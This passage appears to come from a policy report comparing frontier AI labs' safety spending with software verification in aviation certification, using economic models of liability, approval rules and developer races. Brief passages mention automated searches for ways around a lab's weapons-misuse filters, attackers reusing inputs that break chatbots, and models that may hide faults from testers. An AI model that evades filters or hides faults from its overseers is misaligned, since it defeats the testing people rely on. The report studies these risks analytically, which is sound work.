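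AI safety research has a different counterpart in aviation, research on how to show that aircraft are safe, and taxpayers fund much of it. NASA staff helped to write the tutorial on MC/DC, the strictest coverage test, and NASA studied the reasoning behind DO-178C for the FAA. NASA also does this kind of research outside software. *NASA Tests New Probes to Improve SLD Icing Certification Data* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that NASA's Glenn centre completed tests in June 2026 on icing from unusually large supercooled droplets, to help validate the tools that aircraft makers use for FAA certification. There seems to be no public total for aviation's assurance research, so nobody can calculate the industry's equivalent of the 6%.

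Work can also move from research to verification. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. It called this a research problem and was only moderately confident of success. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran from April to September, and met the goal in October, almost three months early. Building the system was research, but running it on the next version of the filters would be much closer to verification.

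### A worked comparison in compute

Suppose a lab uses 100 units of R&D compute and labels 6 of them as safety research. Some of the other 94 go to mixed-purpose work, which improves both safety and capabilities, and some go to evaluation, red-teaming, quality testing and monitoring. The table adds 5, 10 or 20 units from each of these two groups to the 6. These amounts are hypothetical and show how sensitive the result is to what is counted. The table also assumes that the groups don't overlap and that all the added work is part of the 100 units.

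| Mixed-purpose work | With 5 units of evaluation and monitoring | With 10 units | With 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 16% | 21% | 31% |
| 10 units | 21% | 26% | 36% |
| 20 units | 31% | 36% | 46% |

Only one of the nine combinations reaches the range for certified software. To reach 40%, the lab would have to reclassify 34 units as safety, more than a third of the compute it did not label as safety. It would have to reclassify 44 units to reach 50%, and 64 units, about two thirds of that compute, to reach 70%.

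If the typical share for certified software is half, the original gap is 44 percentage points. Adding 5 units of each kind of work closes 23% of that gap, adding 10 closes 45%, and adding 20 closes 91%. Differences in counting could therefore explain anything from a minor part of the gap to nearly all of it.

The top of that range is probably too high. If the 20 units of monitoring and evaluation were in addition to the R&D compute, the total would rise to 120 units and the highest share in the table would fall from 46% to 38%. Mixed-purpose work is also a poor match for verification. Training a model to follow instructions may make it both safer and more useful, but an avionics company would call this development because it changes the product instead of checking it.

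A stricter comparison leaves out research on methods, since the aviation figures do too. Suppose 50 of the 100 units go to research that isn't tied to a particular model, including the 6 units of safety research, and the other 50 go to building and checking models that the lab intends to use or sell. If evaluation and monitoring take 5, 10 or 20 of those 50 units, their share is 10, 20 or 40%. Only the 40% share reaches the bottom of the range for certified software.

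No lab appears to have published the numbers needed to replace these assumptions. Even the detailed scheme from Dean and Larsen would not supply them, because it groups evaluations with coding agents and models' attempts during reinforcement learning under "internal inference". Westover and Sheffield think the boundaries are too fuzzy to measure perfectly which activities end up improving capabilities. A separate line for evaluations would be easier to produce, because a lab knows when it is running a test.

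Testing also looks smaller when measured by compute than by labour. Training a model on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as having the model read or write one. If a lab trains a model on 10 trillion tokens and then runs tests that involve 10 billion, the tests use about one three-thousandth as much compute as the training. A hundred such rounds would use about 3% as much, but designing the tests and studying the results could occupy a large team. Records of how technical staff divide their time would be much more comparable to the SHOLIS data. The outside counts of safety staff can't replace those records because they omit the hours that other staff spend on testing.

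### The effect of an enormous compute bill

Salaries are a large part of the cost of avionics software, and a computer that runs tests overnight costs little compared with the engineers who read the results. Frontier AI has a different cost structure. Epoch AI, drawing on reporting by The Information, estimates that Anthropic's expenses in 2025 were about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models.

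Suppose a lab with that $4.1 billion training bill also paid its technical staff $1 billion, and they spent half their time on checking, as in certified software. If 6% of the training compute also went to safety, the lab would spend $500 million on staff time for checking and $246 million on compute for safety, or 15% of the combined $5.1 billion. The salary figure and the division of time are invented, but they show that a lab could devote as much of its staff time to checking as aviation does and still report a low share of spending.

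A company's safety share can also fall while its safety spending rises. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If a company with the same compute spending had used $1 billion of it for safety in 2025 and $2 billion in 2026, its safety spending would have doubled, but its safety share would have fallen from 6% to 4%.

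Whether the amount spent or its share of the total matters more depends on how the need for checking grows. In avionics, each new requirement needs its own reviews and tests, so verification grows roughly with the software. Ten times as much training compute does not create ten times as many requirements, and a lab can reuse many of its tests on a larger model. But a more capable model may be able to do more damage and may be better at hiding faults from its testers. If a lab's models grow more dangerous faster than the lab learns how to control them, a large safety budget gives little assurance of safety.

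### Why DO-178C does not fit a neural network

The technical explanation for the gap is that labs can't buy DO-178C-style verification at any price, because it depends on requirements that reviewers can trace to lines of code.

Software on an aircraft might have to find the runway in pictures from a camera on the nose. A programmer could write rules about straight edges, painted markings and the angle between the runway's two sides, and a reviewer could trace each rule to a requirement. Developers of a neural network instead collect thousands of labelled pictures and let a training program adjust millions of numbers until the network's answers match the labels. No particular number stands for a runway edge, so a reviewer can't trace the requirement to find the runway to individual parts of the network. EASA says more cautiously that the behaviour of such systems may be difficult to describe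 fully by passing requirements down from one level to the next.

Structural coverage doesn't help much either. The program that runs a simple network mostly multiplies, adds and replaces negative results with zero, over and over, so a single picture could run every statement in it. Engineers could certify that this program does its arithmetic correctly and still know almost nothing about whether the network recognises a wet runway at dusk.

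A neural network whose learned numbers stay fixed after training will generally give the same answer each time it receives the same picture. The difficulty is that engineers can't reliably predict its answer to a picture they have not tried. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of a European standards group working on AI in aviation, describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", which is misleading for many aviation networks.

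Engineers can test a neural network on many images, but testing alone can't show that its failure rate is very low. If a system passes *n* independent, representative trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials, which may be feasible, but showing a rate below one in a billion takes about three billion. Conventional software has the same problem, but engineers can also rely on requirements, reviews and code coverage. Much of that evidence is unavailable for a neural network.

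A general chatbot is even harder to test. The runway detector has one task, and its makers can list the distances, weather and light in which it must work. People can ask a chatbot about anything, and some of them deliberately search for inputs that make it fail. Random trials are then a poor way to estimate the failure rate, because an attacker who finds one input that works can keep using it.

The technical explanation has limits, however, because planning, version control and quality assurance hardly depend on the technology. The lack of a method for tracing requirements into a neural network is not a reason to neglect them.

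### Aviation's draft rules for machine learning

The aviation industry has been looking for a substitute for years. The US standards body SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. The committee first examined how and why existing standards can't be reliably used for AI, and SAE published the results as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*. The committee is now writing a standard for machine learning, numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. EASA is also developing guidance and regulations.

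| Document | Purpose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | guidance on machine learning that assists or cooperates with people | published in March 2024 |
| EASA Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation | comments closed in March 2026, with EASA's responses still due in September |
| EASA's second proposal | rules for individual areas of aviation | announced for 2026 |
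| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | guidance on more techniques and on advanced automation | released in June 2026, with comments due by 12 August |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | joint standard for developing and checking machine-learning systems | draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 |
| Three reports supporting ED-324 | use cases, reinforcement learning and other information | drafts, with a target date of 30 June 2027 |

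EASA's approach, which its 2024 concept paper calls "learning assurance", moves much of the evidence from the code to the data and the training process. A developer first declares the conditions in which the system will operate, then shows that it selected and labelled its data properly and that the data represent those conditions. Tests must show that the network generalises, meaning that it works on data not used in training, and that it is robust, meaning that small disturbances don't cause large errors. EASA also ran a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval, on practical methods for checking these properties.

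For the runway detector, reviewers would ask whether the pictures include enough wet runways, low sun and worn paint. Even if they do, that can't guarantee that the network learned the right thing from them. It might have learned to recognise the grass beside the runway, and then fail in a desert. Engineers would have to think of that possibility and test for it.

The published proposals also stop well short of large general-purpose models. EASA's first regulatory proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). It deals with supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves generative AI, which includes chatbots, for a later extension (Avionics and Testing Innovations, *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*). Proposed Issue 03, which is draft guidance and not law, adds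 reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules or logic), and systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

The joint standard is also late. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave a publication target of June 2026. That target has since moved back six months, and the report on gaps in reinforcement learning will not follow until 2027. Standards committees are slow for many reasons, including that companies and authorities must agree. Still, specialists from industry, government and universities have worked on comparatively narrow systems for seven years without publishing a standard, which supports the view that the technical problem is real.

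### Whether a missing method justifies low spending

Critics of the labs can accept all of this and still argue that a missing method is a reason to delay use. Aviation largely follows that policy. EASA insists that AI "cannot lower safety expectations", so a developer without convincing evidence must give the system a less critical job or wait. EASA's September conference featured ten AI systems chosen from 50 submissions, and Ryan describes three of them. One helps pilots compare options but leaves the decision to them, another analyses safety reports, and the third helps engineers with certification paperwork.

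EASA also allows developers to check the output instead of the AI. If engineers fully and independently verify everything a tool produces, the tool may not need qualification. An AI system could write avionics code under this rule as long as the code passed all the usual reviews and tests. Frontier labs can do the same where checking is easy, for example by running a mathematical proof through a trusted proof checker. Checking output works less well for long tasks on the open internet, where a monitor has to judge an action before anyone knows its consequences.

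The comparison with aviation is somewhat unfair, because waiting would hurt a frontier lab much more than an aircraft manufacturer. Airliners already fly safely without neural networks, so a manufacturer that waits five years for a standard still has aircraft to sell. A frontier lab sells little besides AI. Waiting would also deny people the models' benefits, which might include life-saving medical research. These arguments concern whether the benefits justify the risk, though, and they apply whether or not a verification method exists.

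Critics also argue that labs should spend more on finding a way to verify models. The lack of a known method would keep verification spending low, but it is a reason to spend heavily on research. It therefore explains a shortage of DO-178C-style checking much better than it explains a small research budget.

Gan supports this reply with an economic model. A lab divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers, and safety research builds knowledge that reduces the risk of a catastrophe. Gan compares rules that set a constant share of compute for safety. In the model, committing to a share before anyone knows which safety technology will work has little downside, unless the safety research also advances capabilities. If that is right, a lab can reserve compute for safety before it knows which method to use.

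In Gan's baseline, taking compute from customers and spending more of it on safety early on lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 51%. Where the probability starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Taking compute from capabilities research gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each new capability arrives, but it also keeps the world exposed for longer at each level of capability. In the baseline, the best rule that also cut capabilities research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point. Gan's results therefore support more safety research more clearly than they support delay.

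These percentages depend on the model's assumption that compute produces useful safety knowledge, and a defender of low spending might dispute that. A lab could double its safety compute and only run larger versions of experiments that don't answer the main question. It might also lack people with good ideas about what to run. In that case money would help only slowly, by paying to train researchers and try many approaches.

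The limited evidence from inside the labs suggests that at least some of them could have used more resources for safety work. OpenAI's superalignment team wanted more chips than it received, so a lack of ideas was not its only constraint. Anthropic's early success with automated red-teaming shows that a lab can sometimes produce a better test when it sets a specific goal and a deadline. But the problem was narrow, and outperforming a few hundred bounty hunters does not show how many ways around the filters remain.

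Proposals to increase safety research differ on when it should happen. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends a minimum share of compute for safety research, which the government would adjust as capabilities change. To avoid arguments over what counts as safety, auditors would check that the lab publishes all code and results from that compute, with limited exceptions. A lab would have little reason to pass off capabilities work as safety research, since its competitors could read it. The think tank IFP proposes waiting until automated AI research passes a defined risk threshold, after which the government would encourage labs to move resources from the risky activities into safer research or wider use of AI.

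Waiting for a threshold avoids spending on a danger that may not appear, but it assumes that funding will produce useful methods quickly. Aviation's experience with machine learning is discouraging. The joint committee began work in 2019, and a lab that waits until its models are clearly dangerous may not have seven years to develop them.

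## Economic models of how much a developer will spend on safety

How much a company spends on safety depends partly on how much of the damage from an accident it would have to pay for. Shavell (2005) sets out the standard economic model of this choice in *Liability for Accidents* and credits its main results to Brown (1973). In this model, a company pays for precautions and also bears an expected loss, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by its cost. It chooses the level of precaution that minimizes the total.

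### The cost-minimising model

If a developer spends *s* on safety, its total cost is

cost = *s* + *p*(*s*) × *L*

where *p*(*s*) is the probability of an accident and *L* is the loss the developer itself would bear. Shavell assumes only that spending lowers the probability and that each further dollar lowers it by less. A simple formula with both properties is *p*(*s*) = *p*₀e^(−*ks*). Here *p*₀ is the probability with no safety spending, and *k* measures how effective the spending is.

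The developer should keep spending until one more dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly a dollar. This happens when *kp*₀*L*e^(−*ks*) = 1, so the best amount is

*s** = ln(*kp*₀*L*)/*k*

For example, let *p*₀ be 10%, *k* be 0.5 per billion dollars and *L* be $100 billion. Each extra billion spent on safety cuts the remaining probability of an accident by 39%. The developer does best by spending about $3.2 billion, which leaves a 2% chance of an accident. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real AI lab.

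Now suppose the accident would cost $1,000 billion in total. Of this, $900 billion is external harm, which falls on people other than the developer and its customers. The best amount of safety spending for society is about $7.8 billion, which lowers the probability of the accident to 0.2%. Raising spending from $3.2 billion to $7.8 billion costs $4.6 billion and reduces expected harm by $18 billion, but the developer receives only $1.8 billion of that saving. A developer that cares only about its own costs will therefore stop at $3.2 billion.

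Spending rises slowly with the loss. With these values of *p*₀ and *k*, every tenfold increase in *L* adds the same $4.6 billion, and a developer that would bear less than $20 billion spends nothing at all. The effect of *k* is less obvious:

| Effectiveness *k*, per $ billion | Developer's choice if it bears $100 billion | Best amount if the full loss is $1,000 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0 | $23.0 billion |
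| 0.5 | $3.2 billion | $7.8 billion |
| 2 | $1.5 billion | $2.6 billion |

A developer might spend little because safety work is so effective that a small amount is enough, or because it is so ineffective that the developer gives up. A lab with no accepted way to verify its AI models is in a situation like the second case. Such a lab may also spend too little on looking for one. In the economic model, research that raised *k* from 0.1 to 0.5 would save society about $23 billion in safety spending and expected harm. The developer would save less than $5 billion, so it would not pay more than that for the research.

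The formula gives a dollar amount, not a share of the budget. Spending of $3.2 billion is 32% of a $10 billion research budget and 3.2% of a $100 billion one. In this model, a lab whose budget grows tenfold has no reason to spend more on safety unless the growth also makes an accident more likely or more costly.

### Adding an approval rule

Suppose an authority adopts an approval rule that forbids sales until the developer has spent a required amount on safety. Real authorities usually require evidence of safety rather than a set amount of spending, but producing it costs money, so the effect is similar.

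If the authority requires $7.8 billion, the developer in the example has total costs of $8.0 billion, including its expected loss, compared with $5.2 billion without the rule. It will comply if it expects to earn more than $8.0 billion before these costs, and will otherwise abandon the product. A product that would earn $6 billion would reach the market without the rule but not with it.

That outcome may be good for society, because the unregulated product would cost $23 billion in safety spending and expected harm. It may be bad if customers would gain far more from the product than they pay for it. A developer that complies has no reason to exceed the requirement, because it would choose to spend less on its own. The authority therefore has to choose the level well. A $2 billion requirement, for example, would not affect a developer that would have spent $3.2 billion anyway.

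### When liability is not enough

Courts can also make developers take external harm into account through strict liability, under which a developer pays for all the harm it causes. *L* then becomes $1,000 billion, and the developer chooses to spend $7.8 billion without an authority telling it to. The court only has to measure the harm after an accident.

Under a negligence rule, the developer pays for harm only if it took less care than the court's standard. If the court sets the standard at $7.8 billion, the developer will meet it. Shavell points out two disadvantages of this rule. The court has to work out the right level of care, and a careful developer doesn't pay for accidents that happen anyway. In the example, $2 billion of expected harm remains for each product. A developer would launch a product that earns $9 billion before safety costs, even though its safety spending and expected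 harm come to $9.8 billion.

Strict liability gives the right incentive only if the developer can pay and victims can make it pay. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether the company can pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk, and what each system costs to run.

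A developer with assets of $100 billion can't lose more than that, so even under strict liability it will spend only $3.2 billion on safety. Anthropic held $131 billion when it filed to sell shares to the public, which would cover about an eighth of a $1,000 billion loss. The negligence rule can work for developers with fewer assets, because a developer that meets the standard escapes liability completely. In the example, meeting the standard becomes the cheapest choice once a developer has about $370 billion in assets. Under strict liability, it would need the full $1,000 billion to choose the same level of care.

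A developer may also escape a lawsuit. Victims may not know which model caused the harm, or each may lose too little to make suing worthwhile. A catastrophe that destroyed the courts would prevent any lawsuit. If a developer with unlimited assets expects to pay in only one case out of four, its expected payment after an accident falls to $250 billion, and it will spend $5.1 billion on safety. If it also has only $100 billion in assets, it will spend less than $500 million.

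Either liability or regulation can work better, depending on who knows more about the risks. If companies know more, liability lets them use that knowledge, whereas a regulator may demand the wrong precautions. But a regulator that has tested products from many companies may know more than any one of them. Liability usually costs less to run, because courts act only after harm has occurred, while a regulator also has to check products that would never have caused harm.

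Shavell's 1983 working paper of the same title concludes that authorities should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. His companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), finds that using both regulation and liability is generally better than relying on either alone. In the model, regulation falls short because the authority lacks perfect information, and liability falls short because companies can escape suits or run out of money.

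An AI developer that causes a catastrophe may lack the assets to pay for the harm or may escape suit, and both are strong reasons for regulation. But the labs probably know more about their models than any regulator does, so a regulator could easily get detailed requirements wrong. Shavell's argument therefore supports some direct regulation of frontier AI more clearly than it supports any particular spending requirement.

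### Races between developers

The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), includes neither liability nor approval. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between zero and a maximum, *μ*, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins.

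The winner's safety level is its probability of success, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of building a successful AI and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

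Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others choose. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth the safety level times *e*. But the cut only adds risk when the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or at 1 if that is lower, so more teams mean less safety.

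When every team knows the others' capabilities, the strongest team cuts safety only as much as it must to stay ahead of the second. Its safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* at 1, the chance of disaster is 20% if the lead is 0.8 and 80% if it is 0.2. Additional teams increase the risk because they tend to shrink the lead.

Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these probabilities of disaster when *μ* is 2 and *e* is 1:

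| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| only their own | 33% | 67% |
| everyone's | 42% | 67% |

With five teams and full information, halving the enmity lowers the probability from 67% to 45%. But adding teams doesn't always raise the probability. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With *e* at 0.5 and *μ* at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the probability from 4.7% to 4.0%.

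The most surprising result in *Racing to the Precipice* is that information makes the race more dangerous. A later model reaches a different conclusion. Gan (2026) reports in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose how fast to advance over time, and find that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slow pace. One likely reason for the difference is that the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once, so they can't make slowing down conditional on a rival doing the same and have no use for information about whether it has. Labs make many choices over several years, so the later result is more relevant to agreements between them.

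Gan also finds that openness can help, but in a different way. In Gan's model, if every lab publishes its findings about capabilities immediately, no lab can get ahead, so all of them slow to the pace they would choose if they decided together. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams know how strong their rivals are but can't acquire those strengths. Gan concedes that in practice labs publish late and keep some research private, and that what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

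Gan distinguishes two reasons why labs race. A lab that speeds up bears only part of the extra risk of catastrophe, and it improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If a common rule set the labs' research shares in their joint interest, the period would last 69 months and the probability would fall to 4.1%.

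Removing the prize first, while each lab still bears only part of the risk, closes more than 90% of the difference in probability. Removing it second closes less of the difference, and the average over both orders is 65%. The average falls to 44% if the probability at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

These results depend heavily on how Gan set the strength of the contest. Gan assumed that racing labs put half of their compute into capability research, then chose the contest strength that produces that share. The contest therefore accounts for any of the labs' speed that doesn't come from the other motives. If real labs move fast because they think the risk is small, the model would overstate the effect of competition on their speed.

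### Gan's model of where safety compute comes from

Gan models one regulated lab over the same takeoff period, but studies who should give up compute for safety research. At full speed, the lab puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months.

In a year of safety research at the 5% share, the lab learns enough to cut all later risk to about 36% of what it would otherwise be. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from studying the models the lab already runs. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so raising the share from 5% to 14.8% makes the lab learn only about 36% faster.

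Taking the extra compute from customers reduces their service but doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research has a mixed effect on risk and also makes customers wait longer for better models.

Gan compares taking safety compute from customers with taking it from capability research, by how much risk each removes for the same loss of service. The better source depends on whether the lab can use its research compute for customers as soon as the takeoff period ends. If it can, customers lose a lot of service when takeoff finishes late, so it is better to take safety compute from them. If it can't, they lose little from the delay, and capability research is the better source. In the baseline, capability research is better if customers would receive less than 63.5% of all compute after takeoff.

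In the baseline, customers can lose 11.5% of the value of the service they would have received during the takeoff period, equal to about two months of average service. A constant safety share of 14.8%, taken entirely from customers' compute, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. A plan that starts with more than a third of compute in safety research and returns to 5% halfway up the capability scale lowers it to 51%. Early safety research takes less from customers because the lab has less compute at that point, and the knowledge protects against nearly all the later risk.

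The plan removes almost half of the cumulative hazard, *H*, when it lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. *H* is Gan's total of the risk over time, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so *H* falls from 1.39 to 0.71. The plan removes the same proportion of the hazard when the starting probability is 25%, which is why that falls to 14%.

The benefit of starting early is more certain than where the extra safety compute should come from. It should come from capability research, whatever happens afterwards, if that research takes more than about 64% of compute at full speed. Gan calculates from Anthropic's share filing that at least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, which suggests Anthropic should take the extra compute from capability research. However, the 73% includes free users and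 internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

Gan's baseline also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. In one test where the danger continued, a constant rule with the same limit on lost service left the probability of catastrophe at 99%. The model includes only one lab, so it omits how rivals might respond when that lab slows down.

### Proposed minimum shares

Several people have proposed a minimum safety share or a related limit without using a model like Gan's. OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% was an early voluntary version. The later proposals apply to different totals, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

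Gan reports that Bengio and colleagues (2024) called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use combined. The figure appears to be a judgement about priorities, not a calculation of how much risk the money would remove.

AI Futures Project suggests minimums of 70% of all compute for customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for capability research. The safety minimum would start near 5%, low enough to do little harm if labs spent all of it on capabilities. The government would raise the minimum once the arrangement seemed to be producing safety progress. The 25% is an example, and the method of adjusting it matters more than the number.

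Dean and Larsen propose capping capability research instead of setting a minimum for safety. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to prepare a more lasting policy.

The forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) bases its 25% figure on nuclear power, taking the midpoint of estimates that safety accounts for 20 to 30% of a plant's capital cost. The ECI is Epoch AI's index of model capability, on which GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The post assumes that danger doubles with every five points, so a model at 205 would be nearly 150 times as dangerous as GPT-6 Astra. Multiplying the $3 billion to $6 billion lost in the 2026 Binance hack by 150 gives roughly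 the $700 billion cost of the Chernobyl disaster. The author admits that the doubling rule is heavily simplified. Capital cost is also a poor match for compute, since a nuclear plant's safety spending covers concrete and backup pumps as well as analysis.

The order of the proposals changes when they are converted to shares of the same total. In Gan's full-speed split, research of both kinds takes 55% of compute, so a third of research compute would be 18% of all compute, less than AI Futures Project's 25%. Under AI Futures Project's full proposal, research takes 30% of compute, so the 25% safety minimum would be 83% of research compute. Anthropic's reported 6% is also a share of research compute, so it should be compared with the 83%.

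Requiring labs to spend a minimum on safety may achieve little if they can keep racing. In Gan's race model, a rule that every lab put 25% of its compute into safety lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, compared with 4.1% when labs coordinate. The model does not test AI Futures Project's whole proposal, which would also force labs to cut capability research by reserving at least 70% of their compute for customers.

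AI Futures Project would ultimately prefer to limit risk directly, with outside assessors estimating each company's risk and the government setting a maximum. In the project's worked example, three companies each run an average risk of about 1% a month, and the probability of an AI takeover falls from 75% to 40%. The project calls this limit "enormously high" and contrasts it with the FAA's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A risk limit would make a fixed spending share unnecessary, but only if the assessors could estimate the risk reasonably well.

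### The missing measurements

Theory can show which way a change pushes spending. For example, in the cost-minimising model, a developer that bears less of the loss never spends more on safety, whatever the values of *p*₀ and *k*. The right amount of spending depends on values that nobody has measured, so theory can't show whether 6% of research compute is too little.

A lab that spends $600 million on safety is spending the best amount for society if *p*₀ is 10%, *k* is 0.5, and an accident would cost everyone $27 billion in total. If the accident would cost $1,000 billion, the lab should spend 13 times as much. But if safety work were 20 times as effective, with *k* at 10, about $700 million would be enough even for the larger loss. People who disagree about whether labs spend enough could therefore be using the same formula with different inputs.

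Gan's results have the same weakness. The 18 months, the 75% and the 40% all come from a worked example that AI Futures Project offered only as an illustration. Gan set the productivity of safety research by treating the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause. The finding that safety research greatly lowers the risk therefore rests partly on a judgement that more time for safety would lower it.

Gan lists four things that must be measured to test the model's predictions: research compute, customers' compute use and idle capacity, progress in capabilities, and how quickly particular kinds of safety work reduce the estimated risk. Labs could record the first two from their own systems, and outside tests already track the third. The fourth is the hardest to measure, though a lab could do it for a narrow problem. If it spent $10 million on a misuse filter and the share of attacks that succeeded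 fell from 8% to 2%, *k* would be about 0.14 per million dollars for that filter and those attacks. Nobody can measure *k* this way for loss of control over AI, because there is no record of such catastrophes to compare rates before and after the spending.

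## Approval before sale as an explanation of the gap

In a simple economic model, an approval rule forces a developer to spend more on safety than it would choose to. Aviation law affects spending less directly, by keeping an aircraft out of service until an authority accepts the design. It doesn't set how much manufacturers spend on verification or require them to use DO-178C, although using DO-178C is the surest way to get the software accepted.

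### How a voluntary document becomes an unavoidable cost

In the United States, a civil aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate before anyone may fly it. The maker of a new airliner also needs a type certificate, which the FAA issues when it accepts the design. The regulations state what the design must achieve, such as making catastrophic failures extremely improbable, and the manufacturer must show that it does. EASA issues type certificates for the European Union under similar regulations.

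The FAA's advisory circular AC 20-115D recognises DO-178C as a way to comply with these regulations, but the circular "is not mandatory and does not constitute a regulation". A company may therefore choose not to use DO-178C, but it can't adopt the standard for Level A software and then leave out MC/DC because the tests cost too much.

A company can legally use an alternative to the standard, but this is difficult because it must convince the authority that its method is good enough, as well as that its software passes. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), an alternative must give an equivalent level of software safety, and EASA must approve it for each product. FAA's *AC 20-171* (2011), written for the older DO-178B, let companies replace all or part of that standard if they showed how their own approach met the regulations.

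The cost of delay discourages most companies from trying an alternative to DO-178C. Suppose a manufacturer has borrowed $5 billion to develop an aircraft and pays 8% interest a year. Each month without approval costs it about $33 million in interest while the aircraft earns nothing. All of Harpia's Level A flight-control software might have cost about $41 million at American rates, only a little more than one month's interest. If an alternative saved $5 million of verification but added a month of negotiation, the manufacturer would be about $28 million worse off.

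The grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX shows how much approval is worth to a manufacturer. Authorities grounded the aircraft in March 2019, after two crashes, and the FAA did not clear it to fly again until November 2020. Boeing could not deliver new ones in the meantime, and in January 2020 it stopped building them for several months. However, the FAA had approved the original design, so approval does not guarantee that a manufacturer has checked enough.

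### Who wrote DO-178C and who pays for it

A joint committee of EUROCAE and its American counterpart, RTCA, wrote DO-178C. Its members came largely from aircraft makers, avionics suppliers, tool vendors and the authorities. Many of the companies that would have to pay for verification therefore helped decide how much was enough. They could object to requirements they considered impractical, and they had a reason to favour a standard close to their existing practice.

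Suppliers also accept a cost more easily when every rival has to pay it. Suppose two suppliers bid to make a flight computer, and each could write the software for $20 million without certification or $28 million with it. If certification were optional, a supplier that skipped it could undercut the other by $8 million. When both must certify, neither loses the contract by doing so, and the aircraft maker pays most of the extra cost.

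The industry's acceptance had limits. Manufacturers complained about the cost of approval, which led the FAA to commission its survey in the 1990s. Still, no manufacturer could avoid that cost alone. AI labs could write a similar standard together, but without an approval rule, any lab could ignore it when a rival was about to release a better model.

### Whether effort follows the mandate

If approval before sale explains the spending, developers should put less effort into verification where nobody requires it. The best test would compare similar systems built with and without that requirement, but the available evidence is much less direct.

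US military aircraft don't need an FAA type certificate. The armed services judge the airworthiness of their own aircraft and can choose a software standard for each contract. The mandate to verify software remains even without a civil regulator, because a military buyer can refuse software that lacks the evidence. SHOLIS, the British naval helicopter system, had to meet defence standards instead of DO-178, and its verification share was within the range of the civil avionics figures. One project isn't conclusive, but it suggests that a demanding customer can have much the same effect as an aviation authority.

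American car makers certify their own vehicles as meeting the federal safety standards, and the regulator can test cars already on sale and order a recall. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, is voluntary in the United States, although a car maker can require it in contracts with suppliers. Comparing the software for electronic steering with that for fly-by-wire would help to show what approval before sale adds, though imperfectly, because a car maker can spread the cost of verification over far more vehicles. None of the records behind the 40 to 70% range for certified software comes from a car maker, so they don't show whether verification effort differs along with the law.

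IEC 61508 is not a law either. A chemical plant regulator may treat it as good practice, and a plant's owner may ask suppliers for a certificate, while a factory buying a conveyor belt controller may not ask for compliance or a certificate. Some manufacturers sell both an ordinary version of an industrial controller and one certified for safety functions. Comparing the hours spent on each version would come close to a natural experiment, but breakdowns of effort under IEC 61508 are hard to find.

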